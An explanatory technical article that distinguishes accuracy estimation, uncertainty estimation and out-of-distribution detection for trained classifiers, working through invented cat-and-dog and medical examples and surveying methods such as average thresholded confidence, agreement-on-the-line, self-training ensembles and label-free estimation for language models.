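# Accuracy estimation, uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection: how three evaluation tasks differ

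## Three questions about a trained model, and what each answer looks like

Accuracy estimation, uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection are three machine learning tasks that assess how far people can trust a trained model on new data. Accuracy estimation predicts one number for a whole unlabeled test set, the share of the model's outputs that are correct. Uncertainty estimation gives each input a score for how far to trust the model's output on it. Out-of-distribution detection decides whether each input comes from the same source as the training examples. Researchers often conflate the three, partly because the same easily computed number serves as a first attempt at all of them. But the tasks have different right answers, and a method that does well at one may do badly at another.

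Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one class from a fixed list. Developers train a classifier on labelled examples and then test it on other labelled examples that they kept out of training. Once the classifier is in use, its inputs usually arrive without labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) points out that fresh labels are expensive and slow to collect, especially when the data keep changing, whereas unlabelled inputs are plentiful. All three tasks start with a trained model and a stream of unlabelled inputs.

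### A classifier and five photographs

Take a neural network with two possible answers, cat and dog. Its layers turn a photograph into a vector of numbers, and the vector just before the last layer holds the network's features. The last layer turns the features into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, and a formula named softmax converts them into probabilities. For K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

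pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)).

The classifier outputs the class with the largest probability. That probability, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the most common stand-in for the model's confidence. The table gives invented logits for five photographs.

| Photograph | Logits (cat, dog) | Output | MSP | Output right? | From the same source as the training examples? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
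| Clear cat | 4.0, 1.0 | cat | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| Clear dog | 0.5, 3.0 | dog | 0.92 | yes | yes |
| Blurred dog | 1.0, 2.0 | dog | 0.73 | yes | debatable |
| Ambiguous animal, in fact a dog | 1.2, 1.0 | cat | 0.55 | no | yes |
| Airplane | 3.6, 0.4 | cat | 0.96 | no | no |

The airplane gets the highest confidence of the five. The formula allows this because the probabilities of cat and dog must add up to one, leaving none for "neither". The example comes from Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), who note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a cat-dog classifier may confidently mislabel an airplane if the picture contains the features that separate cats from dogs.

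The last column needs more exact terms. The training distribution is the probability distribution over inputs X and labels Y that the training examples come from. An input from this distribution is in-distribution (ID), and any other input is out-of-distribution (OOD). The ambiguous animal is hard to classify but in-distribution, since the training photographs included animals like it.

Data can depart from the training distribution in more than one way. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in kind or frequency, but the right label for a given input stays the same (P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not). Blur is a typical example, because the right label for a blurred image of a dog is still "dog". Under new-class shift, as with the airplane, the input's true class is not among the model's possible answers, so every answer is wrong. Much of the literature calls this "semantic shift", including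 *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021). *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two shifts by whether an image still belongs to one of the training categories.

The term "covariate shift" also has a stricter sense, which Garg and colleagues use in their theory. It adds the condition that the training distribution could have produced every test input. A badly blurred photograph may fail that condition, but most authors who work with images still call such blurring covariate shift.

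### The three tasks defined

For accuracy estimation, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, give a definition that fits most of the field. Let f be the model and U a test set of n inputs x, each with a true label y that the method never receives. Then

acc(f, U) = (number of inputs in U with f(x) = y) / n.

The method receives f, labelled data from the training distribution and the inputs of U. It returns an estimate of acc(f, U), and its error is the absolute difference between the estimate and the true value. The classifier above has a true accuracy of 60% on its five photographs. Using the average MSP as the estimate would give 82%, an error of 22 percentage points. The mean absolute estimation error is the average of these errors over many test sets. No method can estimate acc(f, U) from these inputs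 without some assumption about how the new data differ from the training data. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the common assumption is that P(Y|X) has not changed.

Uncertainty estimation assigns a confidence score s(x) to every input x. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard definition of calibration, which requires that a fraction s of the outputs with confidence s be correct. For example, outputs with 80% confidence should be correct 80% of the time. Failure detection (also called "failure prediction" or "misclassification detection") requires only that correct outputs score higher than incorrect ones, so that a user can discard outputs that score below a chosen threshold.

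The usual measure of such an ordering is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of wanted items that score above a threshold against the share of unwanted ones that do, as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen wanted item scores above a randomly chosen unwanted one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ordering. When the wanted items are right outputs and the unwanted ones are wrong outputs, the measure is called the failure AUROC. Among the four animal photographs, MSP achieves a failure AUROC of 1, since all three right outputs score above the single wrong one. With the airplane included, there are six pairs of a right and a wrong output. MSP orders three of them correctly, so the value drops to 0.5.

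OOD detection also returns a score per input and compares it with a threshold. In Zhu and colleagues' formal statement, the test data mix ID and OOD inputs in unknown proportion, and the detector accepts an input as ID when s(x) reaches the threshold. Developers normally have no OOD examples beforehand, or none that resemble those they will meet. The OOD AUROC is the chance that a random ID input scores above a random OOD one. All four animals score below the airplane, so if the blurred dog counts as ID, MSP has an OOD AUROC of 0, which is worse than guessing. The five photographs are made up, so they are not evidence of how good MSP is in general, but the example shows that the same scores can separate correct from incorrect predictions perfectly and still rank ID and OOD inputs exactly backwards. As Jaeger and colleagues write out, the failure AUROC and the OOD AUROC have the same formula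 and differ only in the hidden label.

| | Accuracy estimation | Uncertainty estimation | OOD detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit judged | A whole test set | One input and the model's output for it | One input |
| What the method is given | The model, labelled data from the training distribution, the unlabelled test set | The model and the input; often labelled ID data for fitting the score beforehand | The input and the training data, usually by way of a model trained on them |
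| What it returns | One number, the estimated accuracy | A confidence score for the output | A score, and with a threshold a verdict of ID or OOD |
| Hidden fact it is scored against | The true accuracy on the set | Whether this output is correct | Whether this input comes from the training distribution |
| Usual metric | Mean absolute estimation error | Failure AUROC; AURC, the error rate among accepted outputs averaged over all thresholds; calibration error | OOD AUROC; FPR95, the share of OOD inputs let through when the threshold keeps 95% of ID inputs |
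| Decision it serves | Whether to keep using the model on these data, or pay for labels and retrain | Whether to act on this output or pass the case to a person | Whether the model should answer at all, or whether the input needs separate handling |

The decisions in the last row arise at different times and often fall to different people. Chen and colleagues present accuracy estimation as a way to avoid paying for labels when the model is still working well, which is a decision for whoever maintains the system. Yang and colleagues give examples from single moments of use, in which a food classifier should refuse a selfie or a driving system should hand control to the driver when a scene is unlike anything in its training data.

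Confidence scores and OOD detectors both act on single inputs, so the difference between them is easier to miss. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compares the two on the same classifier of electrical brain recordings. It reports that rejecting outputs with low maximum softmax probability (MSP) raised accuracy on familiar recordings but gave no effective protection against unfamiliar ones. The OOD detector accepted 98.5% of inputs when all were familiar and 49.5% when unfamiliar ones were mixed in, and accuracy on the accepted inputs stayed close to 81% in both cases. The best uncertainty measure also depends on the use. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) found that the best measure for deciding when to abstain is matched to the loss the user cares about, while a different measure, mutual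 information, did best at flagging OOD inputs.

### What the right answers depend on

Suppose the developers replace the cat-or-dog classifier with a better one, which recognises the ambiguous animal as a dog. Its output on that photograph is now correct, so a failure detector that still flags it makes a mistake. The photograph's origin, however, has not changed. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is right, and a perfect error monitor as one that rejects everything outside that scope. The perfect monitor therefore changes with the model's weights, while a perfect OOD detector depends only on the task and the training data. Under new-class shift, every OOD input is also an error, whichever model is in use, but many errors also occur on ID inputs.

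Whether an input comes from outside the training distribution does not depend on the model, but it can still be unclear. Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and ran a trained network on them. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the originals and 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. There is no factor at which the images obviously leave the training distribution, and at a factor of 2 the network still gets four in five right. Labeling these images OOD is therefore the experimenter's choice, and it affects a detector's measured performance. In the example above, moving the blurred dog from ID to OOD raises the OOD AUROC of MSP from 0 to 0.33, even though the MSP scores stay the same. The airplane is clearly OOD, which is one attraction of new-class shift as a test.

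As one remedy, Guérin and colleagues consider calling a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. This removes the ambiguity, but OOD status then depends on the model and applies only to sets of images, not to individual ones. They set this approach aside because it addresses a different problem from the one most OOD research studies. That problem is close to accuracy estimation.

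Accuracy only makes sense for a set of inputs. If a classifier has an accuracy of 60% on five photographs, two are misclassified, but they could be any of ten possible pairs. Accuracy also depends on which inputs are in the set. If 95 clear photographs are added and the classifier gets them all right, accuracy rises from 60% to 98%, but the classifier still labels the airplane a cat with a confidence of 0.96. The higher accuracy may satisfy someone deciding whether to keep the classifier, but it should not satisfy someone about to act on the airplane's label. Chen and colleagues therefore pose finding individual errors as a second, harder task, in which the method must return the misclassified inputs themselves.

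### How the tasks became entangled

Much of the overlap goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). The paper posed two problems, predicting whether a trained classifier errs on a given test example and whether an example comes from a different distribution than the training data. It proposed the same score for both, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which requires no extra computation because the classifier already produces it.

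Hendrycks and Gimpel tested MSP on errors by comparing its values for a classifier's right and wrong outputs on a test set. The failure AUROC was 0.93 on CIFAR-10, with a network that misclassified 4.96% of the test images. They tested MSP on origin by taking the CIFAR-10 test images as ID and photographs from SUN, a collection of 397 kinds of scene, as OOD, and the AUROC was 0.95. They cautioned that the scores rank examples usefully but that their absolute values are misleading. MSP averaged 80% on the network's wrong outputs and 72% on the SUN photographs, and a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average of 91%.

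The design sometimes mixed correctness with origin. The ID side of the OOD test consists of only correctly classified test images in one passage and all test images in another. Using only the correctly classified images makes a test of origin depend partly on correctness, although for CIFAR-10 the choice can shift the AUROC by about five points at most, since so few images are misclassified. The OOD examples included scenes, noise, speech with background sounds added and, for a classifier trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, reviews of other products. The classifier can still be right about a product review, because the review is also positive or negative. Later OOD research concentrated on examples from new classes, which a classifier cannot label correctly.

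*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate it. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still includes their baseline, MSP, among the methods to beat. *VOLTA* (2026) treats it as a reference point, though it repeats the objection that softmax confidence can become arbitrarily high on OOD inputs. Detecting ID errors and detecting OOD inputs have meanwhile grown into separate literatures. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) describes the two problems as having similar objectives but posing fundamentally different challenges, and *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) reports that current metrics still largely score them separately.

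MSP also came to accuracy estimation from OOD detection. Garg and colleagues cite its success there as their reason for trying it on a whole test set. Their method estimates accuracy as the share of unlabelled inputs whose confidence exceeds a threshold.

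## Estimating accuracy on a test set without labels

The crudest way to estimate a model's accuracy on new data is to use its accuracy on the validation set, the labelled examples that developers kept out of training. This works well if nothing important has changed, but the estimate can otherwise be far off. In *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) ran 12 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, on six newer test sets of the same kinds of object, which included sketches, artistic renderings and video frames. Accuracy on the new sets differed from validation accuracy by 23 percentage points on average.

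Accuracy estimators try to shrink that error by using the unlabelled test set as well. An invented example shows how several of them work. On its validation set, a classifier has an accuracy of 80% and an average confidence, measured by MSP, of 88%. On the test set, its average confidence is 79%.

### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The average confidence method (AC) estimates accuracy as the mean MSP over the test set, which is 79% here. This estimate is right if the classifier is calibrated on the test set. But neural networks are often overconfident, and tend to become more so when the data shift. Developers can correct the confidences on the validation set, but the correction may not hold on new data. The example classifier is already overconfident by eight points on its validation set, so 79% is probably too high.

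Guillory and colleagues proposed the difference of confidences (DoC), which uses the validation set to remove that bias:

estimated accuracy = validation accuracy − (mean confidence on the validation set − mean confidence on the test set).

In the example this gives 80 − (88 − 79) = 71%. The method assumes that the classifier is overconfident by the same amount on both sets. If the overconfidence grows with the shift, 71% is still too high. Garg and colleagues reverse the sign of the difference in their description of DoC, so that a fall in confidence would lower the estimated error rate. The version above follows the original definition.

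On the six newer test sets, AC's estimates differed from the true accuracy by 9.2 points on average, and DoC's by 7.2. Guillory and colleagues reduced the error to 5.0 points by fitting a regression on labeled, artificially corrupted images to predict the drop in accuracy from the drop in confidence. This method did much worse on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers. Accuracy there was 87 points below validation accuracy. AC's estimate was off by 47.6 points, and the estimate from DoC with the regression was off by 38.9.

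### Importance weighting and the need for an assumption

Importance weighting starts from the labelled validation examples and counts each one more or less heavily, so that together they resemble the test set. With m validation examples xᵢ and their labels yᵢ,

estimated accuracy = (1/m) · Σ w(xᵢ) · 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ], where w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x).

The term 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ] is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose three quarters of the validation photographs were taken in daylight and a quarter at night, and the classifier is 90% accurate on the daylight photographs and 50% accurate on the night ones. The validation accuracy is then 80%. If the test set has the opposite mix, the weighted estimate is 0.25 × 90 + 0.75 × 50 = 60%.

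The calculation is correct under covariate shift in the strict sense, which excludes new kinds of input. If the test set also contains foggy scenes and the validation set has none, there are no foggy examples to give more weight to. The ratio w(x) is also hard to estimate for inputs as complex as photographs. Garg and colleagues therefore grouped inputs by the classifier's confidence and weighted the groups, but they found the result highly sensitive to the number of groups and their boundaries.

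Different assumptions about the shift can lead to different accuracy estimates from the same data. For example, a classifier might label a patient ill whenever a certain sign is present. In the training distribution, half of the patients are ill, and the sign appears in 60% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, so the classifier is right 75% of the time. In a new batch of patients without diagnoses, the share with the sign rises from 35% to 55%.

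Under covariate shift, a patient with the sign is as likely to be ill as before (6 in 7), and a patient without it is as likely to be healthy (9 in 13). The accuracy is then 0.55 × 6/7 + 0.45 × 9/13, or 78%. Under label shift, which an epidemic could cause, the proportion of ill patients changes, but the sign is as common as before among the ill and among the healthy (P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not). For 55% of patients to have the sign, 90% must then be ill, and the accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 63%. The two cases can't be distinguished from unlabelled patients alone, however many there are.

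The numbers here are invented, but Garg and colleagues make the same argument with a mixture of two bell curves. They also prove that one can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new data only if the labelled training distribution, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave a single possible P(Y|X) for the new data. P(Y|X) also gives the best label for every input, so determining accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier, and no estimator can work for every kind of shift.

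*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* shows the problem with a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. The quantity to estimate is the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1. When customers became less active, the estimate from importance weighting was off by only 0.01. When a simulated fault in the data pipeline recorded zero activity for half of the customers, the error rose to 0.16, worse than the 0.09 from assuming no change. Many customers with a recorded activity of zero were still active, so zero no longer meant what it had meant in the training data. Another method, which assumed that the records had changed but the outcomes had not, was off by 0.05 under the pipeline fault and by 0.41 under the real change in behaviour.

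### Agreement between models

Another family of estimators compares the predictions of several models. In the simplest version, developers train a second network on the same examples with different random choices and run both networks on the test set. They use the share of inputs on which the two networks agree as the estimate of accuracy.

Agreement differs from accuracy in two cases. When both networks give the same wrong answer, the method counts the output as correct. When the first network is right and the second is wrong, it counts the first network's output as an error. The estimate is exact if the two cases are equally common. Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) explain why they tend not to be under shift in *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*. The two networks share their training data, design and learning procedure,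 so they may well make the same mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, and the method then overestimates accuracy.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses agreement to estimate accuracy without assuming the two are equal. Earlier work had shown that many models' accuracies on new data, plotted against their accuracies on familiar data, often lie close to a straight line. That line makes it easy to predict a model's accuracy on the new data, but drawing it requires labels for that data. Baek and colleagues made the same plot for agreement between pairs of neural networks, which requires no labels. When the accuracies lay on a line, the agreements did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept.

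Before fitting the line, they transform each percentage with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which straightens the relation. Their simpler method, ALine-S, has three steps:

1. For every pair of networks, compute the agreement on the validation set and on the test set.
2. Fit Φ⁻¹(test agreement) = a · Φ⁻¹(validation agreement) + b.
3. For each network, compute Φ⁻¹(estimated accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(validation accuracy) + b, and transform back.

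For CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. It therefore gives an estimated accuracy of 88.6% for a network with 95% validation accuracy. The line through the true accuracies, which can only be fitted with labels, gives 87.9%.

ALine-S uses a network's agreement with others only to fit the line. A second version, ALine-D, also uses it to adjust the estimate for that network. If the line holds for both accuracy and agreement, then for any two networks h and h′

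½[Φ⁻¹(test acc. of h) + Φ⁻¹(test acc. of h′)] = Φ⁻¹(test agreement) + a · {½[Φ⁻¹(val. acc. of h) + Φ⁻¹(val. acc. of h′)] − Φ⁻¹(val. agreement)}.

Every term on the right-hand side is known once *a* has been fitted. Each pair of networks gives one such equation, and with three or more networks there are enough equations to solve for all the unknown accuracies by least squares.

ALine-D's average error was 1.1 points on CIFAR-10.1, compared with 6.0 for plain agreement. On satellite images from later years and other regions, it was 1.3 points, compared with 9.0. Users can tell beforehand whether to trust the method by checking whether the agreements lie on a line. They did not lie on a line for two of the datasets, one of tissue images from different hospitals and one of wildlife photographs from different cameras, and the error rose to about 5 points on both. Plain average confidence had a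 slightly lower error on the wildlife photographs, at 4.5 points. ALine-D needs several networks, but Baek and colleagues showed that snapshots from a single training run can be used instead, with errors of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on a newly collected ImageNet test set. The agreement line seems to match the accuracy line only for neural networks, since the two did not coincide for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests.

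### Regression on artificially shifted data

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, treat each dataset as one training example for a second model that predicts a classifier's accuracy. They begin with labelled photographs from the training distribution and make many altered copies of the whole set. In each copy they replace the backgrounds with a patch from another photograph and apply three of six transformations, such as rotation or a change of brightness. Because the labels remain valid, Deng and Zheng can compute the classifier's true accuracy on every copy. They then fit a regression that predicts this accuracy from statistics of the classifier's features, and apply it to the unlabelled test set.

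The main statistic is the Fréchet distance between the features of the training set and those of the altered set. With feature means μ and μ′ and covariance matrices Σ and Σ′, it equals

‖μ − μ′‖² + Tr(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½).

Accuracy falls as this distance grows, with a rank correlation of about −0.91 across the altered sets. A small neural network predicted the accuracy of a handwritten-digit classifier from the distance, the means and a summary of the covariances. It predicted 64.1% on digits from postal mail, which matched the true accuracy, and 27.5% on photographs of house numbers, where the true accuracy was 25.5%.

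Distance alone can give a poor estimate of accuracy. One of the natural-image test sets, Caltech, shows objects against plain backgrounds, so it differs greatly from the cluttered training photographs but is also easier to classify. The classifier's true accuracy on Caltech was 93.4%, but a linear regression on the distance predicted 79.8%. The neural network, which uses more information than the distance, predicted 89.4%.

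The regression is also less reliable when the real shift doesn't resemble the artificial ones it was trained on. Guillory and colleagues trained regressions on artificial corruptions of ImageNet. On other artificial corruptions, the Fréchet distance predicted accuracy as well as DoC did, with an error of 3.9 points. On the sketches, renderings and other natural shifts, the Fréchet distance did worse than average confidence, which requires no training. Deng and Zheng acknowledge that if the test set has entirely different classes, their method will still return an estimate, but it will clearly be wrong. They suggest using OOD detection to reject such inputs first.

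### Average Thresholded Confidence

Deng and Zheng also tried simply counting the test inputs whose MSP exceeded a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 the typical error (root mean square) was 1.5 points on natural images, which beat their regression, but 18.1 points on digits. Raising the threshold to 0.9 increased the errors to 7.0 and 25.6 points. Without test labels they had no way to pick a good threshold. Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), the method of Garg and colleagues, picks it on the validation set:

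1. Compute the classifier's accuracy on the validation set.
2. Give every validation input a confidence score. This can be MSP or negative entropy, Σ pₖ log pₖ, which is higher when the probability is concentrated on few classes.
3. Set the threshold so that the share of validation scores below it equals the validation error rate.
4. Estimate accuracy on the test set as the share of test scores above the same threshold.

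The example classifier has a validation accuracy of 80%, so the threshold is the value that 20% of the validation scores fall below. If 35% of the test scores fall below it, the estimated test accuracy is 65%.

The inputs below the threshold are not necessarily the ones the model gets wrong. Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs, and the model gets 140 of the 350 below the threshold right and 510 of the 650 above it. The true accuracy is (140 + 510)/1,000, which matches the estimated 65%. But a person who checked only the low-scoring outputs would review 140 correct ones and miss 140 errors among the high-scoring ones.

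The estimate minus the true accuracy equals the share of wrong outputs above the threshold minus the share of right outputs below it. Step 3 makes these two shares equal on the validation set. ATC is accurate on the test set when they are also equal there, whatever their size. It can therefore work even with a score that does not separate right outputs from wrong ones well.

Garg and colleagues analyse an artificial problem in which the balance holds exactly. A linear classifier uses two features, one that always indicates the right class and one that usually does. The shift changes how often the second feature is misleading, and they prove that ATC remains correct however often this happens. A numerical example shows why. Suppose the margin is positive when the output is right and negative when it is wrong, and confidence grows with the margin's absolute value. Suppose also that margins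 are spread evenly from −2 to 4 among inputs whose second feature is misleading, and from 4 to 10 among all other inputs. The errors are the inputs with margins between −2 and 0, a third of the misleading group. A threshold at an absolute margin of 1 also has a third of that group below it, those with margins between −1 and 1. Half of these are right, and they offset the errors between −2 and −1, which ATC counts as correct. If misleading inputs become more common, the number of errors and the number of inputs below the threshold grow equally, so the estimate stays exact.

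A shift that changes the margins disrupts this balance. If the misleading group runs only from −2 to 0.5, 80% of its outputs are wrong but only 60% fall below the threshold, so ATC overestimates accuracy. Garg and colleagues prove that such a bias occurs under a shift of this kind, in which the reliable feature takes a narrower range of values.

ATC was tested on image and text classifiers, with each trained model kept fixed while the test set varied. Training was repeated four times per dataset to reduce the effect of chance. On natural shifts of ImageNet, ATC with negative entropy had a mean absolute estimation error of 0.80 percentage points, compared with 6.23 for plain disagreement between two models and 5.76 for DoC. These results used confidences adjusted by temperature scaling, a simple correction for overconfidence fitted on the validation set.

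ATC did much worse when the classes stayed the same but their members changed, as when a network learns "dog" from some breeds and is tested on others. On two datasets of this kind, Living-17 and Nonliving-26, its estimates were off by 11.4 and 18.3 points. The other estimators were off by between 23 and 32 points. On Living-17 with members of each class seen in training, ATC was off by only 4.2 points under comparable changes in image quality and collection. These results date from 2022, and later comparisons have been less favourable to ATC.

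### Self-training ensembles, which also mark individual errors

Chen and colleagues estimate accuracy by trying to identify each input that the deployed model f misclassifies. They train an ensemble of new models and mark an input as misclassified if too few of them agree with f on it. The estimated accuracy is the share of inputs left unmarked.

For this to work, the ensemble must agree with f where f is right and disagree where f is wrong. Agreement is fairly easy to achieve, because the ensemble learns from the same labelled data as f. Disagreement is harder, because models that learn from the same data tend to make the same mistakes. When f gets an input wrong, the ensemble may get it right, for instance after adapting to the rainy images in the test set. Or its members may give many different wrong answers, so that most of them differ from f. Such varied wrong answers can reveal the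 error even when the object belongs to a class that none of the models was trained on.

One round of this usually finds only some of the errors, so the method repeats it:

1. Train an ensemble on the labelled training data and the unlabelled test inputs.
2. Mark the test inputs on which the ensemble disagrees with f.
3. Give each marked input a provisional label other than f's output, such as the majority vote of the ensemble.
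4. Train a new ensemble with these provisional labels as extra data, at a low weight, and mark errors again.

The provisional labels may be wrong. They mainly keep the ensemble disagreeing with f on the inputs already marked, while its members can still differ on the rest. Where the labels are right, they also help the next ensemble find more errors.

Chen and colleagues prove bounds on this method's mistakes. Let ν be the average error rate of the ensemble members on inputs that f classifies correctly, and suppose the method marks an input when fewer than a share τ of the members agree with f. If f is correct on an input, the method marks it only when a share of more than 1 − τ of the members are wrong, so it marks at most ν/(1 − τ) of the inputs that f classifies correctly. With ν = 2% and τ = 0.6, this bound is 5%. A similar bound limits how many of f's errors the method fails to mark,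 provided that the ensemble is diverse enough where it is wrong.

The bound for finding individual errors adds the false alarms to the missed errors. The bound for estimating accuracy uses only the larger of the two, because false alarms lower the estimate and missed errors raise it. These mistakes offset each other, as they do in ATC, so the same ensemble can estimate accuracy better than it finds individual errors.

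In experiments on 59 image and text tasks, the method was better than earlier ones at both estimating accuracy and finding individual errors. On the wildlife photographs of iWildCam, it reduced the error in estimated accuracy by at least 70% and improved the F1 score for finding individual errors by at least 4.7%. The method takes considerable computation because every new test set requires several rounds of training.

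### Classifier methods in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods measure how widely a classifier's predictions spread over the classes, called dispersity, as well as how confident they are. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) combines the two measures and requires no extra training. Dispersity is included because a classifier that performs poorly may assign nearly all inputs to a few classes with high confidence.

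Zang and colleagues formalize a related idea with optimal transport, which measures the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. Their method for radar detectors assigns a label to every output, keeping the labels in the same proportions as in the training data. Giving an output a label to which the classifier assigned probability p adds a penalty of 1 − p, and the method chooses the labels that minimize the total penalty. The average penalty is the estimated error rate.

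Suppose the training data were half cats and half dogs, and that on 100 new photographs the classifier outputs "cat" 80 times and "dog" 20 times, always with 95% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 95%. Optimal transport assumes that the class proportions have not changed, so it must relabel 30 of the "cat" outputs as dogs. It counts each of those as 0.95 of an error and each of the other 70 outputs as 0.05 of an error. The total is 32 errors, so the estimated accuracy is 68%. Average confidence is equivalent to keeping every output's label, which always gives the smallest total error, so the transport estimate of accuracy can never be higher. If the new photographs really do contain 80 cats, 68% is far too low.

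*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces FRAP, a method that adds a second model with much broader training, CLIP. CLIP was trained to match images with text, so it can classify a photograph by comparing it with the written name of each class. Its raw probabilities are almost equal across classes, so FRAP first rescales them to resemble those of the classifier under test. It then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model. The score for an image is Σ pₖqₖ, where pₖ is the classifier's probability for class k and qₖ is the averaged one. The score is high when both sets of probabilities are concentrated on the same class. As in ATC, the last step uses a threshold that matches the validation error rate.

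The table shows their comparison alongside two of the 2022 results. All figures are mean absolute estimation errors in percentage points. The ATC rows use negative entropy, and COTT is an earlier optimal-transport method that also applies a threshold.

| Estimator | ImageNet, natural shifts (Garg and colleagues) | Living-17, unseen members of known classes (Garg and colleagues) | Average over 18 groups of test sets (Li, Zhao and colleagues) |
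|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 6.50 | 26.96 | 13.76 |
| Average confidence | 6.02 | 26.11 | 12.30 |
| Difference of confidences | 5.76 | 25.73 | 12.70 |
| Disagreement of two models | 6.23 | 23.53 | 14.87 |
| ATC | 0.80 | 11.39 | 8.48 |
| COTT | – | – | 6.72 |
| FRAP with CLIP | – | – | 6.53 |

FRAP has the lowest average error in the table, but its lead over COTT is small and it came first in only 6 of the 18 groups. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP's output with random probabilities, FRAP's average error rose only to 8.10 points, still slightly below ATC's. Treating CLIP's labels as the truth gave an error of 10.32 points. Much of FRAP's improvement over average confidence therefore seems to come from the threshold, with a smaller gain from CLIP.

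The rankings also change between studies. On shifted images of digits, Garg and colleagues reported an error of 3.5 points for ATC and 14.8 for average confidence, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues reported 13.8 for ATC and 2.0 for average confidence. The two groups used different networks, and Li, Zhao and colleagues included snapshots from various stages of training. Baek and colleagues had already found that ATC is unreliable for models with low accuracy on the new data, which may explain part of the reversal. So an estimator's low average error in a published comparison is weak evidence that it will do well on a different model and shift.

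### Language models

Most of these estimators assume a fixed list of classes with one probability for each. A language model solving a mathematics problem instead writes a long text, and many different texts can contain the right answer. The probabilities it assigns to successive words do not give the probability that the answer is correct.

*Entropy Sentinel* (2026) addresses this by learning how those probabilities relate to correctness. The method computes a set of features from the entropy of the model's next-word distribution over the course of each answer. A separate classifier, trained on a few labelled benchmarks, uses these features to predict the probability that an answer is right. The estimated accuracy on a new benchmark is the average of these predicted probabilities over all its questions. The study covers nine language models and benchmarks in science and mathematics. One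 set-up uses GSM8K (easy school arithmetic) and OlympiadBench (very hard olympiad problems) as the labelled benchmarks, and another uses two benchmarks of intermediate difficulty. The study also applies ATC to the same task. The approach needs no labels for the new benchmark, but it assumes that the link between entropy and correctness carries over from the labelled ones.

Agreement between answers is another possible way to estimate accuracy, and it requires only comparing final answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 265,000 sampled answers to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics problems. The share of a model's answers to a question that matched the most common one only weakly predicted whether that answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. This share was least useful for the most consistent frontier model, whose answers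 agreed with each other more often than other models' answers did but were no more accurate. Using average self-agreement to estimate accuracy would therefore overstate that model's accuracy relative to the others.

Different language models can also make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified the difficulties that students had in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. Their agreement with one another, corrected for chance, was between 0.755 and 0.781, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement with the consensus of human raters was only 0.524 to 0.597. A disagreement-based estimator would have missed the errors the models shared, as it does with two image classifiers trained on the same data.

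Labeling a small random sample of the test set makes it possible to estimate accuracy without any assumption about the shift. The model's accuracy on the sample differs from its accuracy on the whole set by an average of at most about 6.3 points with 40 labels, 4 with 100 and 2 with 400, whatever the true accuracy. Even with 40 labels, this is slightly better than FRAP's average error of 6.53 points for image classifiers. Accuracy estimation without labels is therefore most useful when labels arrive late, when each one is very expensive, or when there are too many test sets to label even a few dozen inputs from each.

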